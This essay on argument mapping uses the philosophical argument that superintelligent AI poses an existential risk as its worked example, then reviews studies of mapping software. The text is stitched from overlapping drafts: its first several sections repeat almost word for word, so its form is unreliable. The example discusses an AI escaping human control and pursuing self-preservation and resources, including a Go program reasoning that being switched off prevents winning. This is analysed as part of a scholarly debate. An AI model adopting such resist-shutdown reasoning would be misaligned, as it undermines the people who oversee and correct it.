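# Argument mapping and its use in disagreements about AI risk

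## What an argument map is and how the software works

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning in which boxes hold claims and lines show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers of critical thinking use these maps to train students, and lawyers had a version for sorting trial evidence more than a century ago. Since 2017, people who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have also tried to map their dispute. Their arguments are scattered across books, papers and forum threads, and two people can reject each other's conclusions for years without finding the step they disagree on.

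Drawing a map requires some decisions that a writer could put off in prose. It does not settle who is right, and it may not make the person drawing it a better reasoner, which is a question for controlled studies. The decisions it requires are easiest to see in an example.

### The parts of a map

An argument map has a single claim at the top, called the contention, with reasons and objections below it. In *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder use the example contention "We should go to Rome for our holidays." One reason, that Rome is beautiful, can stand alone. Another combines the claims that the trip would let the travellers visit relatives and that they really need to visit them. The need to visit relatives is a reason to go to Rome only if the trip would let the travellers do so. Claims that depend on each other in this way are called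 co-premises. An objection is a reason against a claim, such as that flights are expensive and the travellers are short of money. A rebuttal is an objection to an objection, such as that there is plenty of money in the children's bank account.

An inference objection challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion rather than any stated premise, which makes it harder to spot. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 5*, one of the online lessons for the mapping program Rationale, gives an example from the Moon-landing conspiracy theory. Supporters of the theory argue that the American flag moves in the footage and the Moon has no air, so someone must have filmed the scene on Earth. The reply is that vibrations travelling through the pole moved the flag. Someone who gives this reply accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows from them.

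A mind map can look much like an argument map, but its lines show only that ideas are associated. For example, "Rome" might branch into "food" and "heat". These words aren't claims, so nobody can agree or disagree with them, and the lines between them can't be bad inferences.

Davies and colleagues trace the argument map to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* of 1826, whose tree-like notation few people took up. In 1913 the American jurist John Henry Wigmore charted legal evidence with numbered premises. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the "warrant", the claim that justifies the step from the data to the conclusion, its own place in the diagram. Stephen Thomas added linked premises in 1973, which allowed maps to include premises that the speaker had left out. Robert Horn's large printed maps of the 1990s covered, among other things, the debate over whether computers can think.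 The Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder then turned mapping into software. In *Software*, he lists Reason! (1998), Reason!Able (2000), Rationale (2006) and several later tools.

### Building a map: the argument from superintelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct what they take to be the standard argument that AI could end the human species. The first premise, the singularity claim, is that "Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control." The second, philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." On this view, a brilliant machine could care only about counting grains of sand. The conclusion is that "Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity", where an existential risk is a danger on the scale of human extinction.

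The conclusion goes at the top as the contention, and the premises go below it. Each box should hold a single claim, so the singularity claim should be split into the claim that AI will become superintelligent and the claim that people will lose control of it. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, but couldn't show that on a map with one box for both.

Next the mapper has to decide whether the premises are separate reasons or co-premises. Davies and colleagues suggest imagining that one of them is false or missing and asking whether the conclusion could still follow. If the orthogonality thesis were false, and great intelligence always brought good goals with it, an AI beyond human control would be no threat, as Müller and Cannon point out. If superintelligence were impossible, it would hardly matter which goals it could have. Neither premise supports the conclusion without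 the other, so they are co-premises and belong inside one reason.

The map is still incomplete, although it now looks finished. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 2* starts from the "Golden Rule" that every simple argument has at least two co-premises, and adds that people usually leave at least one unstated. Two checks help find the missing ones.

The Rabbit Rule works vertically. Every significant term in the contention must also appear in a premise, just as a rabbit must be put into a hat before anyone can pull it out. Here "superintelligent AI" appears in both the contention and a premise, but "existential risk" appears only in the contention. The argument therefore needs another co-premise, something like "AI that is a realistic prospect, would be out of human control and could have any goals poses an existential risk for humanity." Müller and Cannon make this link in their prose but not in their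 numbered premises.

The claim looks less obvious once it has its own box. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely a real system is to end up with goals that are bad for people. At about this point, Bostrom's own argument includes a further thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI will probably try to preserve itself and gather resources whatever its final goals are. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a web commentary on a map of this debate, notes that Müller and Cannon's version leaves out instrumental convergence. It considers the two versions roughly equivalent. A mapper who had applied the Rabbit Rule might be less sure, because the new co-premise is the claim that instrumental convergence would support.

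The Holding Hands Rule works horizontally. A significant term that appears in a premise but not in the contention must appear in some other premise too. "Out of human control" and "any goals" now do, thanks to the co-premise just added. That leaves "level of intelligence", in the orthogonality thesis. Its only possible partner is the word "superintelligent", and the two connect only if superintelligence is a level of the same thing that the orthogonality thesis is about. Written out in full, the map is:

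- **Contention:** Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.
  - **One reason, with five co-premises:**
    - Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect.
    - Superintelligent AI would be out of human control.
    - Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
    - (Unstated) Superintelligence is a level of intelligence in the sense that the orthogonality thesis uses.
    - (Unstated) AI that is a realistic prospect, would be out of human control and could have any goals poses an existential risk for humanity.

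Müller and Cannon deny the fourth line, which looks like the sort of pedantry that makes students complain about the method.

### Where the objection goes

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence, like a human's but far greater in nearly every field. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given goal. If the senses differ, the premises cannot be combined to support a conclusion. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because the thesis would then apply to only part of a superintelligent machine's intelligence.

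As Müller and Cannon present it, their complaint is an inference objection. There are two ways to draw one. The LibreTexts textbook page *Objections* uses an arrow that points at another arrow. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* treats Müller and Cannon's complaint similarly, using a file format in which each inference is a node that other nodes can attack, and calls the attack an "undercut". Rationale's tutorials instead turn the inference objection into an objection to a premise. ReasoningLab advises writing out all the co-premises first and then finding the one that the objection is evidence against, because in a finished map every inference objection has become an objection to a previously unstated claim.

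Whether a mapper includes unstated co-premises affects the verdict on an argument. Müller and Cannon call the argument invalid, meaning that its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. If the mapper adds the unstated co-premises, the argument becomes valid, and the same objection becomes that one of its premises is false. I don't think the two descriptions differ in substance, but two people who use different conventions could easily believe they disagree.

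## What an argument map is and how the software works

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning in which boxes hold claims and lines show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers use these maps to train students in critical thinking, and lawyers had a version for sorting trial evidence more than a century ago. Since 2017, people who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have also tried to map their dispute. Their arguments are scattered across books, papers and forum threads, and two people can reject each other's conclusions for years without finding the step on which they disagree.

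Drawing an argument map forces a person to make some decisions that a writer of prose can put off. It does not settle who is right, and it may not make that person a better reasoner, which is a question for controlled studies. The decisions it forces are easiest to see in an example.

### The parts of a map

An argument map has a single main claim, called the contention, at the top, with reasons and objections below it. In *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder use the example of a holiday. The contention is that the travellers should go to Rome. One reason, that Rome is beautiful, can stand alone. Another reason contains two claims: the trip would let the travellers visit relatives, and they really need to visit those relatives. The need to see the relatives supports going to Rome only if the trip would make the visit possible. Claims that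 support a conclusion together in this way are called co-premises. An objection is a reason against a claim, such as that flights are expensive and the travellers are short of money. A rebuttal is an objection to an objection, such as that there is plenty of money in the children's bank account.

An inference objection is harder to spot because it targets the step from the premises to the conclusion, not any stated premise. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 5*, one of the online lessons for the mapping program Rationale, gives an example from the Moon-landing conspiracy theory. Conspiracy theorists argue that because the American flag moves in the footage and the Moon has no air, someone must have filmed the scene on Earth. The objection is that vibrations travelling through the pole moved the flag. Someone who makes this objection accepts both premises but denies that they show the scene was filmed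 on Earth.

A mind map can look much like an argument map, but its lines mark only associations between ideas. For example, "Rome" might branch into "food" and "heat". Because these words aren't claims, readers can't agree or disagree with them or judge whether one follows from another.

Davies and colleagues trace the argument map to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* of 1826, whose tree-like notation few people took up. In 1913 the American jurist John Henry Wigmore charted legal evidence with numbered premises. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a separate place in the diagram to the "warrant", the claim that justifies the step from the data to the conclusion. In 1973 Stephen Thomas added linked premises, which let maps include unstated premises. Robert Horn's large printed maps of the 1990s covered, among other things, the debate over whether computers can think. The Australian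 philosopher Tim van Gelder then turned to software. His *Software* lists Reason! (1998), Reason!Able (2000), Rationale (2006) and several later tools.

### Building a map: the argument from superintelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they take to be the standard argument that AI could end the human species. The first premise, the singularity claim, is that "Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control." The second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." On this thesis, a brilliant machine could have no goal except counting grains of sand. The conclusion is that "Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity", meaning a danger on the scale of human extinction.

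The conclusion goes at the top as the contention, and the premises go below it. Each box should hold a single claim, so the singularity claim needs two boxes, one for the claim that superintelligent AI will arrive and one for the claim that people will lose control of it. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, but they couldn't show that on a map with one box for both.

Next the mapper has to decide whether the premises are separate reasons or co-premises. Davies and colleagues suggest imagining that one of them is false or missing and asking whether the conclusion could still follow. If the orthogonality thesis is false and great intelligence always brings good goals, an AI beyond human control would be no threat, as Müller and Cannon themselves point out. If superintelligence is impossible, it hardly matters which goals it could have had. Neither premise supports the conclusion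 without the other, so they are co-premises and belong inside one reason.

The map still has gaps, even though it looks complete. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 2*, the lesson on simple arguments, starts from a "Golden Rule": every simple argument has at least two co-premises, and people usually leave one or more unsaid. Two checks help find the missing ones.

The Rabbit Rule applies vertically. Every significant term in the contention must also appear in a premise, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat without first putting it in. Here "superintelligent AI" meets the rule, but "existential risk" appears only in the contention. The argument therefore needs another co-premise, such as "AI that is a realistic prospect, would be out of human control and could have any goals poses an existential risk for humanity." Müller and Cannon make this link in their prose but not in their numbered premises.

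The claim looks less obvious once it has its own box. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not cover how likely a real system is to end up with goals that are bad for people. At about this point, Bostrom's own argument adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an AI will probably pursue self-preservation and resources as means to its final goal, whatever that goal is. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a web commentary on a map of this debate, notes that Müller and Cannon's version leaves out instrumental convergence, but treats the two versions as essentially the same. A mapper who had applied the Rabbit Rule might be less sure that they are, because instrumental convergence would support the new co-premise.

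The Holding Hands Rule works horizontally. A significant term that appears in a premise but not in the contention must appear in some other premise too. "Out of human control" and "any goals" now do, thanks to the co-premise just added. That leaves "level of intelligence", in the orthogonality thesis. Its only possible partner is the word "superintelligent", and the two connect only if superintelligence is a level of the same thing that the orthogonality thesis is about. Written out in full, the map is:

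- Contention: Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.
  - One reason, with five co-premises:
    - Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect.
    - Superintelligent AI would be out of human control.
    - Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
    - (Unstated) Superintelligence is a level of intelligence in the sense that the orthogonality thesis uses.
    - (Unstated) AI that is a realistic prospect, would be out of human control and could have any goals poses an existential risk for humanity.

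The claim that superintelligence is a level of intelligence, which Müller and Cannon deny, looks like the kind of pedantry that makes students complain about the method. A purely verbal check would have missed it. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) present the Rabbit Rule as a mechanical check on terms, and the argument passes that check because some form of "intelligence" occurs in every premise that needs it. ReasoningLab's versions of both rules cover concepts as well as words, and people will notice the gap only if they ask whether the concept is the same each time.

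### Where the objection goes

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, each in its own sense of "intelligence". In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence, like a human's but far better in nearly every field. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the senses differ, the premises cannot be combined to reach a conclusion. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence does not solve the problem, because the thesis would then hold for only part of a superintelligent machine's intelligence.

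Müller and Cannon present their complaint as an inference objection, which mappers can draw in two ways. LibreTexts' *Objections*, a textbook page, uses an arrow that points at another arrow. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* treats their complaint similarly, using a file format in which each inference is a node that can be attacked, and labels the attack an "undercut". ReasoningLab instead advises writing out all the co-premises first, then finding the one that the objection is evidence against. In a finished Rationale map, every inference objection has become an objection to a previously unstated claim.

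How a mapper treats unstated co-premises affects the verdict on an argument. Müller and Cannon call the argument invalid, meaning that its premises could be true and its conclusion false. If a mapper adds the unstated co-premises, the argument becomes valid, and the same objection is then that one of its premises is false. The difference is not substantive, but two people who use different conventions could easily believe they disagree.

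Müller and Cannon support their objection by trying and failing to repair the argument. If both premises use the general sense of intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a mind that outdoes humans at everything should be able to do this too. If both premises use the instrumental sense, the singularity claim becomes doubtful instead. A Go program with superhuman skill has no information about anything beyond the board, and it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to work this out should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they see no principled line between the two thoughts.

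The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the rebuttal in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But the only standard of "better" it has at that moment is the number of paperclips, so in most situations it will keep its goal. It can consider a thought without accepting it, just as a superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström leaves open the question of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are. If that view is right, a very intelligent machine might discover those truths, though Häggström does not think this possibility is enough to defeat the argument.

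With the rebuttal added, the dispute looks less like one over the definition of a word. Both sides agree that a superintelligent machine could reason about ethics, but they disagree about whether this reasoning would change its goals. The claim that it would is a good candidate for a crux, meaning that changing one's mind about it would substantially change one's view of the main question.

### Rationale, and why it might help

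Rationale builds these conventions into its display. Reasons are green, objections red and rebuttals orange, and co-premises are white boxes inside one coloured area. The colour fades at the edge to suggest that the mapper could always add another premise. Icons mark where a line of reasoning stops at a source, such as a statistic or an expert's opinion. *Argument Mapping* (2013), a rule sheet for users by Critical Thinking Skills BV, tells them to write a full declarative sentence in every box and leave out "because", since the lines show the reasoning. The program limits how boxes can combine but does not check their contents. Davies and colleagues warn that students without a teacher's help can produce unintelligible maps out of fragments and double claims.

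In *The rationale for RationaleTM* (2007), an article for a legal journal, van Gelder offered three overlapping explanations of why such a tool should improve reasoning. Van Gelder also posted drafts of these explanations on a blog, and admitted at the time that there had been little serious research on the matter.

One explanation is usability, though van Gelder does not mean that the program is easy for beginners. He compares it to an advanced windsurfing board, which is miserable for a novice but much better than a beginner's board for someone who has learned to ride it. The alternative tool is prose, which people are so used to that they blame themselves instead of the tool when they lose track of an argument. Prose shows how claims are related through words like "therefore", paragraph breaks and word order, while a map can also use colour, shape, lines and position. Van Gelder concedes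 that the explanation is a tautology for professionals, because "usable" just means that people perform better with the tool. For students, it also implies that they should get more and better practice and keep the skill after they stop using the program. This last claim is worth testing because it could be false.

Another argument for maps is that they make up for the limits of memory. Van Gelder observes that most people struggle to play tic-tac-toe in their heads, and a real debate has far more pieces. He grants that any written notes relieve memory. The advantage claimed for maps in particular is speed. The eye takes in colour and position before the reader attends to the words, so a reader who knows the conventions can tell from the green that the lower claim is a reason for the upper one before reading either. That seems right, though the colour records the mapper's judgement, and a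 reader will absorb a mistaken judgement just as quickly.

The remaining explanation is the form of the maps. In *Rationale why does it work*, van Gelder (2007) places mapping between ordinary prose, which is sloppy, and formal logic, which is so rigid that he calls recommending it for everyday disputes "sophistical sadism". He conjectures that there is a "sweet spot" between the two, and that a format with full sentences, explicit links and stated assumptions comes close to it. Some of the craft can't be reduced to strict rules. For example, claims near the top of a map should be more abstract than claims lower down, but van Gelder found exceptions to every attempt to define this precisely.

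The superintelligence argument fits this account fairly well. A prose writer can slide from one sense of "intelligence" to the other without noticing, but a mapper has to write down a sentence that equates them. A person still has to judge whether that sentence is true. Stephen Simmons, a Rationale user, similarly commented on one of van Gelder's drafts that the program cannot detect a shift of meaning but gives its user a systematic way to look for one.

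### Kialo and the limits of a pro and con tree

Kialo, a debate website with a version for schools called Kialo Edu, requires much less of its users than Rationale does. A discussion has one thesis, or several competing ones, at the top. According to Kialo Edu's *Getting Started with Kialo for Educators*, every claim below is either a pro, which supports the claim directly above it, or a con, which opposes it. Each pro or con can have its own pros and cons, so the discussion forms a tree.

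Participants also vote on claims. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* tells them to rate a claim's impact by combining its veracity with its relevance to the claim above, and to rate a thesis on veracity alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Kialo* approves that the ratings of pros and cons do not affect the parent claim's rating, since the result would depend too much on who happened to take part. Tech & Learning's *What is Kialo?* describes how, in classrooms, students' votes raise or lower each point, while the teacher moderates and can comment on the structure of an argument or the quality of the research.

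Kialo Edu presents this tree as a form of argument mapping, which it is in a loose sense, but the tree cannot mark two claims as co-premises. In the superintelligence argument, for example, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis jointly support the thesis that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. If a user enters them as two pros, the tree displays them as separate reasons, and a reader who rejects one will suppose that the other still counts. If a user enters them together as one pro, a con against it could target either half.

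Müller and Cannon's objection is harder to place. It cannot go as a con under the singularity claim or the orthogonality thesis, because they accept both. It does not belong directly under the main thesis either, because they conclude only that this argument for existential risk fails and allow that there may be another they have not considered. They dispute a link between claims, and Kialo does not let users attach a claim to a link. The impact vote is a partial substitute, since a voter who thinks a pro is true but irrelevant can give it a low score. But a voter who thinks the pro is false would give it the same score, and neither score includes a reason that others could answer.

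Argdown, a notation that Christian Voigt developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lets an author type a map as plain text, which software then turns into a diagram. Indented lines begin with a plus sign for support or a minus sign for attack. The author can also number the premises of a single argument and use a separate symbol for an attack on an inference, so a map can include both the co-premises and Müller and Cannon's objection to the step from them to the conclusion.

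## Controlled studies of whether mapping improves reasoning

In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder maps the case for teaching argument mapping. The contention is that mapping helps build critical thinking skills. The premises are that reasoning is central to critical thinking and that mapping builds skill in reasoning. The second premise is supported by the claims that reasoning is complex, that visualization helps the brain cope with complexity, and that mapping is a way of visualizing reasoning. All of this is plausible, but van Gelder warns that apparent benefits can be illusory, giving the example of doctors who for centuries thought they could see bleeding help their patients.

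The obvious test is a large randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign students to two courses that differed only in the use of maps, then give everyone the same test. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever run such a trial. Universities make it hard to assign students to subjects at random, and keeping two courses equal in content and motivation is also hard.

Researchers have instead run many weaker studies of courses, along with a few experiments on people who use a map for a single task. Teachers want a course to improve how students reason without a map. A reader or an analyst may only want to make a better judgement while using one. Mapping could achieve either goal without the other.

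### Courses in mapping

Most studies of courses test students at the start and end of a semester. From the late 1990s, the Reason Project at the University of Melbourne did this with students who practised on Reason!Able, the forerunner of Rationale. Both times, students took the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and their better result counted for 5% of the course mark to encourage effort. Scores rose by about 20%. Researchers compare gains on different tests by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size, d. The Melbourne gain was about 0.87. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

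Van Gelder pooled 26 of these before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity, students had plenty of homework, and instructors were good at mapping. He compared these gains with figures from other researchers' reviews, in which students gained about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from college teaching of critical thinking in general. On these numbers, mapping courses produce at least twice the gain of critical thinking teaching in general.

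The averages come from different students, teachers and tests, which weakens the comparison. Students who sign up for a demanding course on argument may be people who would improve under any method. The high-intensity courses had more mapping, but also more homework and skilled instructors, which help in most subjects. Van Gelder acknowledges that another teaching method might work just as well.

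The measured effect also depends on the test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) discusses studies in which students took both the California test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The effect on the LSAT questions was only a third as large. Cullen and colleagues trust the LSAT more, because the California test has low internal consistency and its two forms are not equivalent. Most of the earlier studies used the California test, which may partly explain the effect of 0.7.

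A controlled study followed 105 Princeton freshmen who took a 12-week argument-mapping seminar, in classes of fifteen, between 2013 and 2017. In class, they worked in twos and threes to map arguments by professional philosophers while three instructors helped. They spent another five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises, revised their maps after comments from the staff, and received detailed comments on the final versions. The students and a control group of 56 freshmen outside the seminar answered one set of LSAT questions at the start and a different set 85 days later.

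Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, compared with 0.48 more for the control students. The difference is d = 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students had more room to improve because they started slightly lower. Adjusting for this reduces their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still well beyond what chance would easily produce.

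Cullen and colleagues also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 written the same semester by students in a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups had the same readings and topics. A grader who did not know which group had written each essay scored the seminar essays higher, by d = 0.87 (interval 0.26 to 1.48). The sample is small, but the result is encouraging because writing an essay is closer to how people use arguments outside a classroom.

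The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, and students had to apply for it. To make the groups more alike, they recruited controls mainly from freshmen who had wanted a place but not got one. This partly controls for self-selection, but not for differences in motivation at the end of term. The control students received $20 or nothing for taking the second test, while the seminar students had just spent three months on a course they liked very much.

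The weekly feedback is a bigger problem. The control students had no special training in analysing arguments. A seminar with the same texts, homework and individual comments might have produced the same gain with arguments written as numbered sentences instead of diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how much of the improvement came from the diagrams.

Van Gelder's average of 0.7 is a raw gain over a semester, whereas the Princeton result of 0.71 is an advantage over a control group, so the second does not replicate the first. *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023), a Daily Nous guest post presenting a mapping program, seems to combine them when it puts the effect of a mapping course at "0.7-0.71". The Princeton seminar's raw gain was 0.77. The control students gained 0.11, the same figure van Gelder had borrowed for an ordinary semester,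 which supports that part of his comparison.

### Mapping against outlining

A fairer test compares mapping with another method taught for the same amount of time. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) reports an eight-week trial with 81 psychology undergraduates at the University of Galway. One group learned to map arguments, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a third served as the control. By the end, both the mapping and outlining groups scored higher than the control group on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also scored higher than the control group on evaluation, and the outlining group did so on analysis. The mapping and outlining groups' scores did not differ significantly from each other.

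Students who outline also have to decide which claims belong under which, and this may be what helps. With only about 27 students per group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

An older experiment with the program Belvedere points the same way, and it did assign students at random. Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues describe it in *A critical review of argument visualization tools*. Sixty students worked in pairs on an unsolved scientific question, recording the evidence as a graph, a table or plain text. They then took a multiple-choice test and wrote an essay. The table group did slightly better than the graph group, but no difference between the groups was significant. The students had little time with the software, so the result is better evidence about a single session than about a semester of practice.

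That review covered four programs, including Belvedere and Questmap. In the Questmap study, 33 law students used the program in small groups for a semester while 40 classmates did the same assignments by conventional methods. The Questmap students did not score significantly higher on the practice exam. Across the four programs, van den Braak and colleagues found significant benefits only in studies too poorly controlled to establish them. They still thought it reasonable to assume that the tools help, since most results favored them. That is a fair guess, but a flaw shared by several studies can bias all their results in the same direction.

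Researchers at Melbourne tried again in 2011 and 2012, combining mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of dramatic gains, but the results were mixed. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, reviewed them and concluded that mapping probably succeeds as a "mediator in pedagogy". One interpretation is that a map gives a teacher and a student something specific to discuss. A teacher who reads a muddled essay has to guess what the student misunderstood, but can see at once when a box on a map is in the wrong place. Van der Brugge, who also worked on the Princeton study, still considers mapping the method with the clearest case for efficacy.

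This reading fits the results fairly well. The Princeton students got a lot of expert feedback through their maps, and they improved a lot. It would also explain why outlines can work about as well as maps, since a teacher can correct an outline in much the same way. But it is an interpretation after the fact, and none of these studies varied the feedback and the maps separately. Daily Nous also cites a 2016 study by Eftekhari and colleagues in which courses using a mapping program did better than courses using pencil and paper, which suggests that the software matters.

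Nobody seems to have run the larger trial that van Gelder wanted. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualization in higher education, covers 45 studies found in a February 2024 search. It classes none of them as randomised and 34 as quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers compared groups without assigning people to them at random. Twenty-six had fewer than 50 participants. Its authors considered a meta-analysis impractical because the studies' methods differed so much. The final search terms did not include "argument diagram", so the review may have missed some work.

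### Reading someone else's map

Randomised experiments are easier to run when people only have to read a map. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma describe a pilot with North American participants recruited online, with roughly 190 in the main comparison. Everyone read the same argument for a wall on the US-Mexico border, either as prose or as a map. The idea was that people who struggle to follow an argument in prose fall back on their prejudices, and that a map would reduce the need to do so.

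Among participants who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but this gap disappeared among those who read the map. Opponents who read the map rated the argument higher than opponents who read the prose did (d = 0.63). Their support for the wall itself also rose slightly, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.06 for opponents who read the prose, though the confidence interval for that difference reaches zero.

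To test whether people are simply impressed by diagrams, Cullen and Sharma made a jumbled map, with the same claims in boxes but no logical order. It looked just as sophisticated, but readers responded to it as they had to the prose. This is a good control, and it suggests that the structure of the argument accounted for some of the map's effect.

Participants answered comprehension questions, but the reported results are about their attitudes towards the argument, the wall and their opponents. A person who thinks better of an argument may have understood it better, or may have missed its flaws. Cullen and Sharma also tested many outcomes and subgroups in a single pilot, so a few striking results were likely to appear by chance. They planned to replicate the study with other topics.

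In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy instead. They randomly assigned 204 people to puzzles in words or pictures, and to explanations in text or argument graphs. A language model wrote the explanations, and both formats contained the same statements. For each of 15 questions, participants gave a first answer, read the explanation and then chose a final answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

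On the word puzzles, the graphs helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Readers of graphs were 14 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong explanation and 13 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. All of the benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. In an earlier check, half of the explanations for wrong answers drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence. Most of these were in the word puzzles. An argument map should make this kind of error easy to see, because each step has its own line.

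The overall improvement was weaker. When correct explanations were counted too, graph readers made the right decision on hard word puzzles about 6 percentage points more often, which could be chance (p = 0.064). Participants who enjoy effortful thinking had a larger drop in misplaced trust with graphs, but they were also more inclined to reject correct explanations. The graphs may have worked for them partly by making every explanation look more doubtful.

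On the picture puzzles, readers given graphs made the correct decision 17 percentage points less often than readers given text, probably because they had to keep looking back and forth between an abstract diagram and the shapes. They still found the graphs more satisfying and helpful, while people with word puzzles found the graphs less satisfying and harder to use. Whether people like a map is therefore poor evidence of whether it helps them.

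Graphionale also broke Rationale's rule about full sentences by showing a fragment in each box and the whole sentence only when the reader hovered over it. Wang and colleagues chose this design after participants in an earlier study complained that boxes full of text were no easier than reading ordinary text. A more conventional map might have done better or worse.

### Making maps at work and online

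Making a map takes more effort than reading one, and the results vary more from person to person. Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues tested Toulmin's diagrams for MITRE, an American research organisation, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*. Some software for intelligence analysts uses these diagrams, but no earlier controlled study had shown that they helped people evaluate or communicate arguments. Participants worked on two articles of about 2,000 words each. The diagrams helped them evaluate and communicate the argument in one article but not in the other. Participants found the diagrams hard to make, and their versions of the same text differed greatly.

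The differences between versions are a problem for anyone who hopes to use a map to settle what an argument means. They could also be useful, since two people who compare their maps may discover that they read the text differently, but the experiment did not test this.

*The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) reports on the largest trial, Scholio, a randomised field experiment in which more than 1,500 people from around the world discussed the news online. Some used the Deliberatorium, where they built a structured argument map together. Others used Pol.is, which combines comments, survey responses and clustering with some visualization, and takes much less effort to use. Some groups also did an exercise in taking another person's perspective.

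Neither platform significantly reduced the negative feelings participants reported, nor did the exercise. Morrell and colleagues think the likely reason was that the software was unfamiliar and frustrating. If so, the trial is weak evidence about people who already know how to map, but good evidence about what happens when a website presents newcomers with a map. Negative feelings are also an odd measure of a discussion, because a person can be annoyed and still learn something. *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, by Morrell, Smith and Spada, lists intellectual humility and considered judgement among the trial's other outcomes, but gives no results for them.

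Professional analysts have more reason than news readers to use difficult software. In January 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched a programme called CREATE to improve analysts' reasoning through crowdsourcing and structured techniques. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes the four competing systems, two of which had users build formal diagrams. Monash University's BARD used networks of probabilities, and George Mason University's Co-Arg used a descendant of Wigmore's evidence charts.

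A Co-Arg user might start with the hypothesis that a sect has chemical weapons and break it down into claims about expertise, materials and money. A report that one member has a chemistry degree would go under expertise. The user would then rate how credible the report was and how strongly it supported the claim, and the software would take the lower rating as the force of the evidence. Volunteers had to learn this in a couple of hours, which Boicu and colleagues called "a significant challenge".

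The other two systems, Syracuse University's TRACE and the University of Melbourne's SWARM, needed little training. According to Wright's *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (2020), IARPA took only SWARM into the second phase. Volunteers chose which system to use for each problem, so this outcome doesn't establish that diagrams work less well. But in *User-centered design and experimentation to develop effective software for evidence-based reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues on the TRACE team concluded from their own experiments that a light structure works better than a rigid one.

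SWARM ("Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling") did not require its users to draw argument maps, although van Gelder was one of the researchers behind it. Wright explains that team members drafted competing written reports, commented on them and rated them out of 100, then developed the best into a joint report. They could add diagrams if they wanted.

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), the main test of the SWARM platform, compares reports that professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports they produced using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports were better reasoned, by d = 1.37, which is larger than any of the effects from mapping courses. The study measured the quality of the written reasoning, which does not guarantee a more accurate conclusion. The comparison also does not separate the effects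 of teamwork, ratings and the drafting method. It is good evidence that the platform as a whole improves reasoning, but almost no evidence that maps do.

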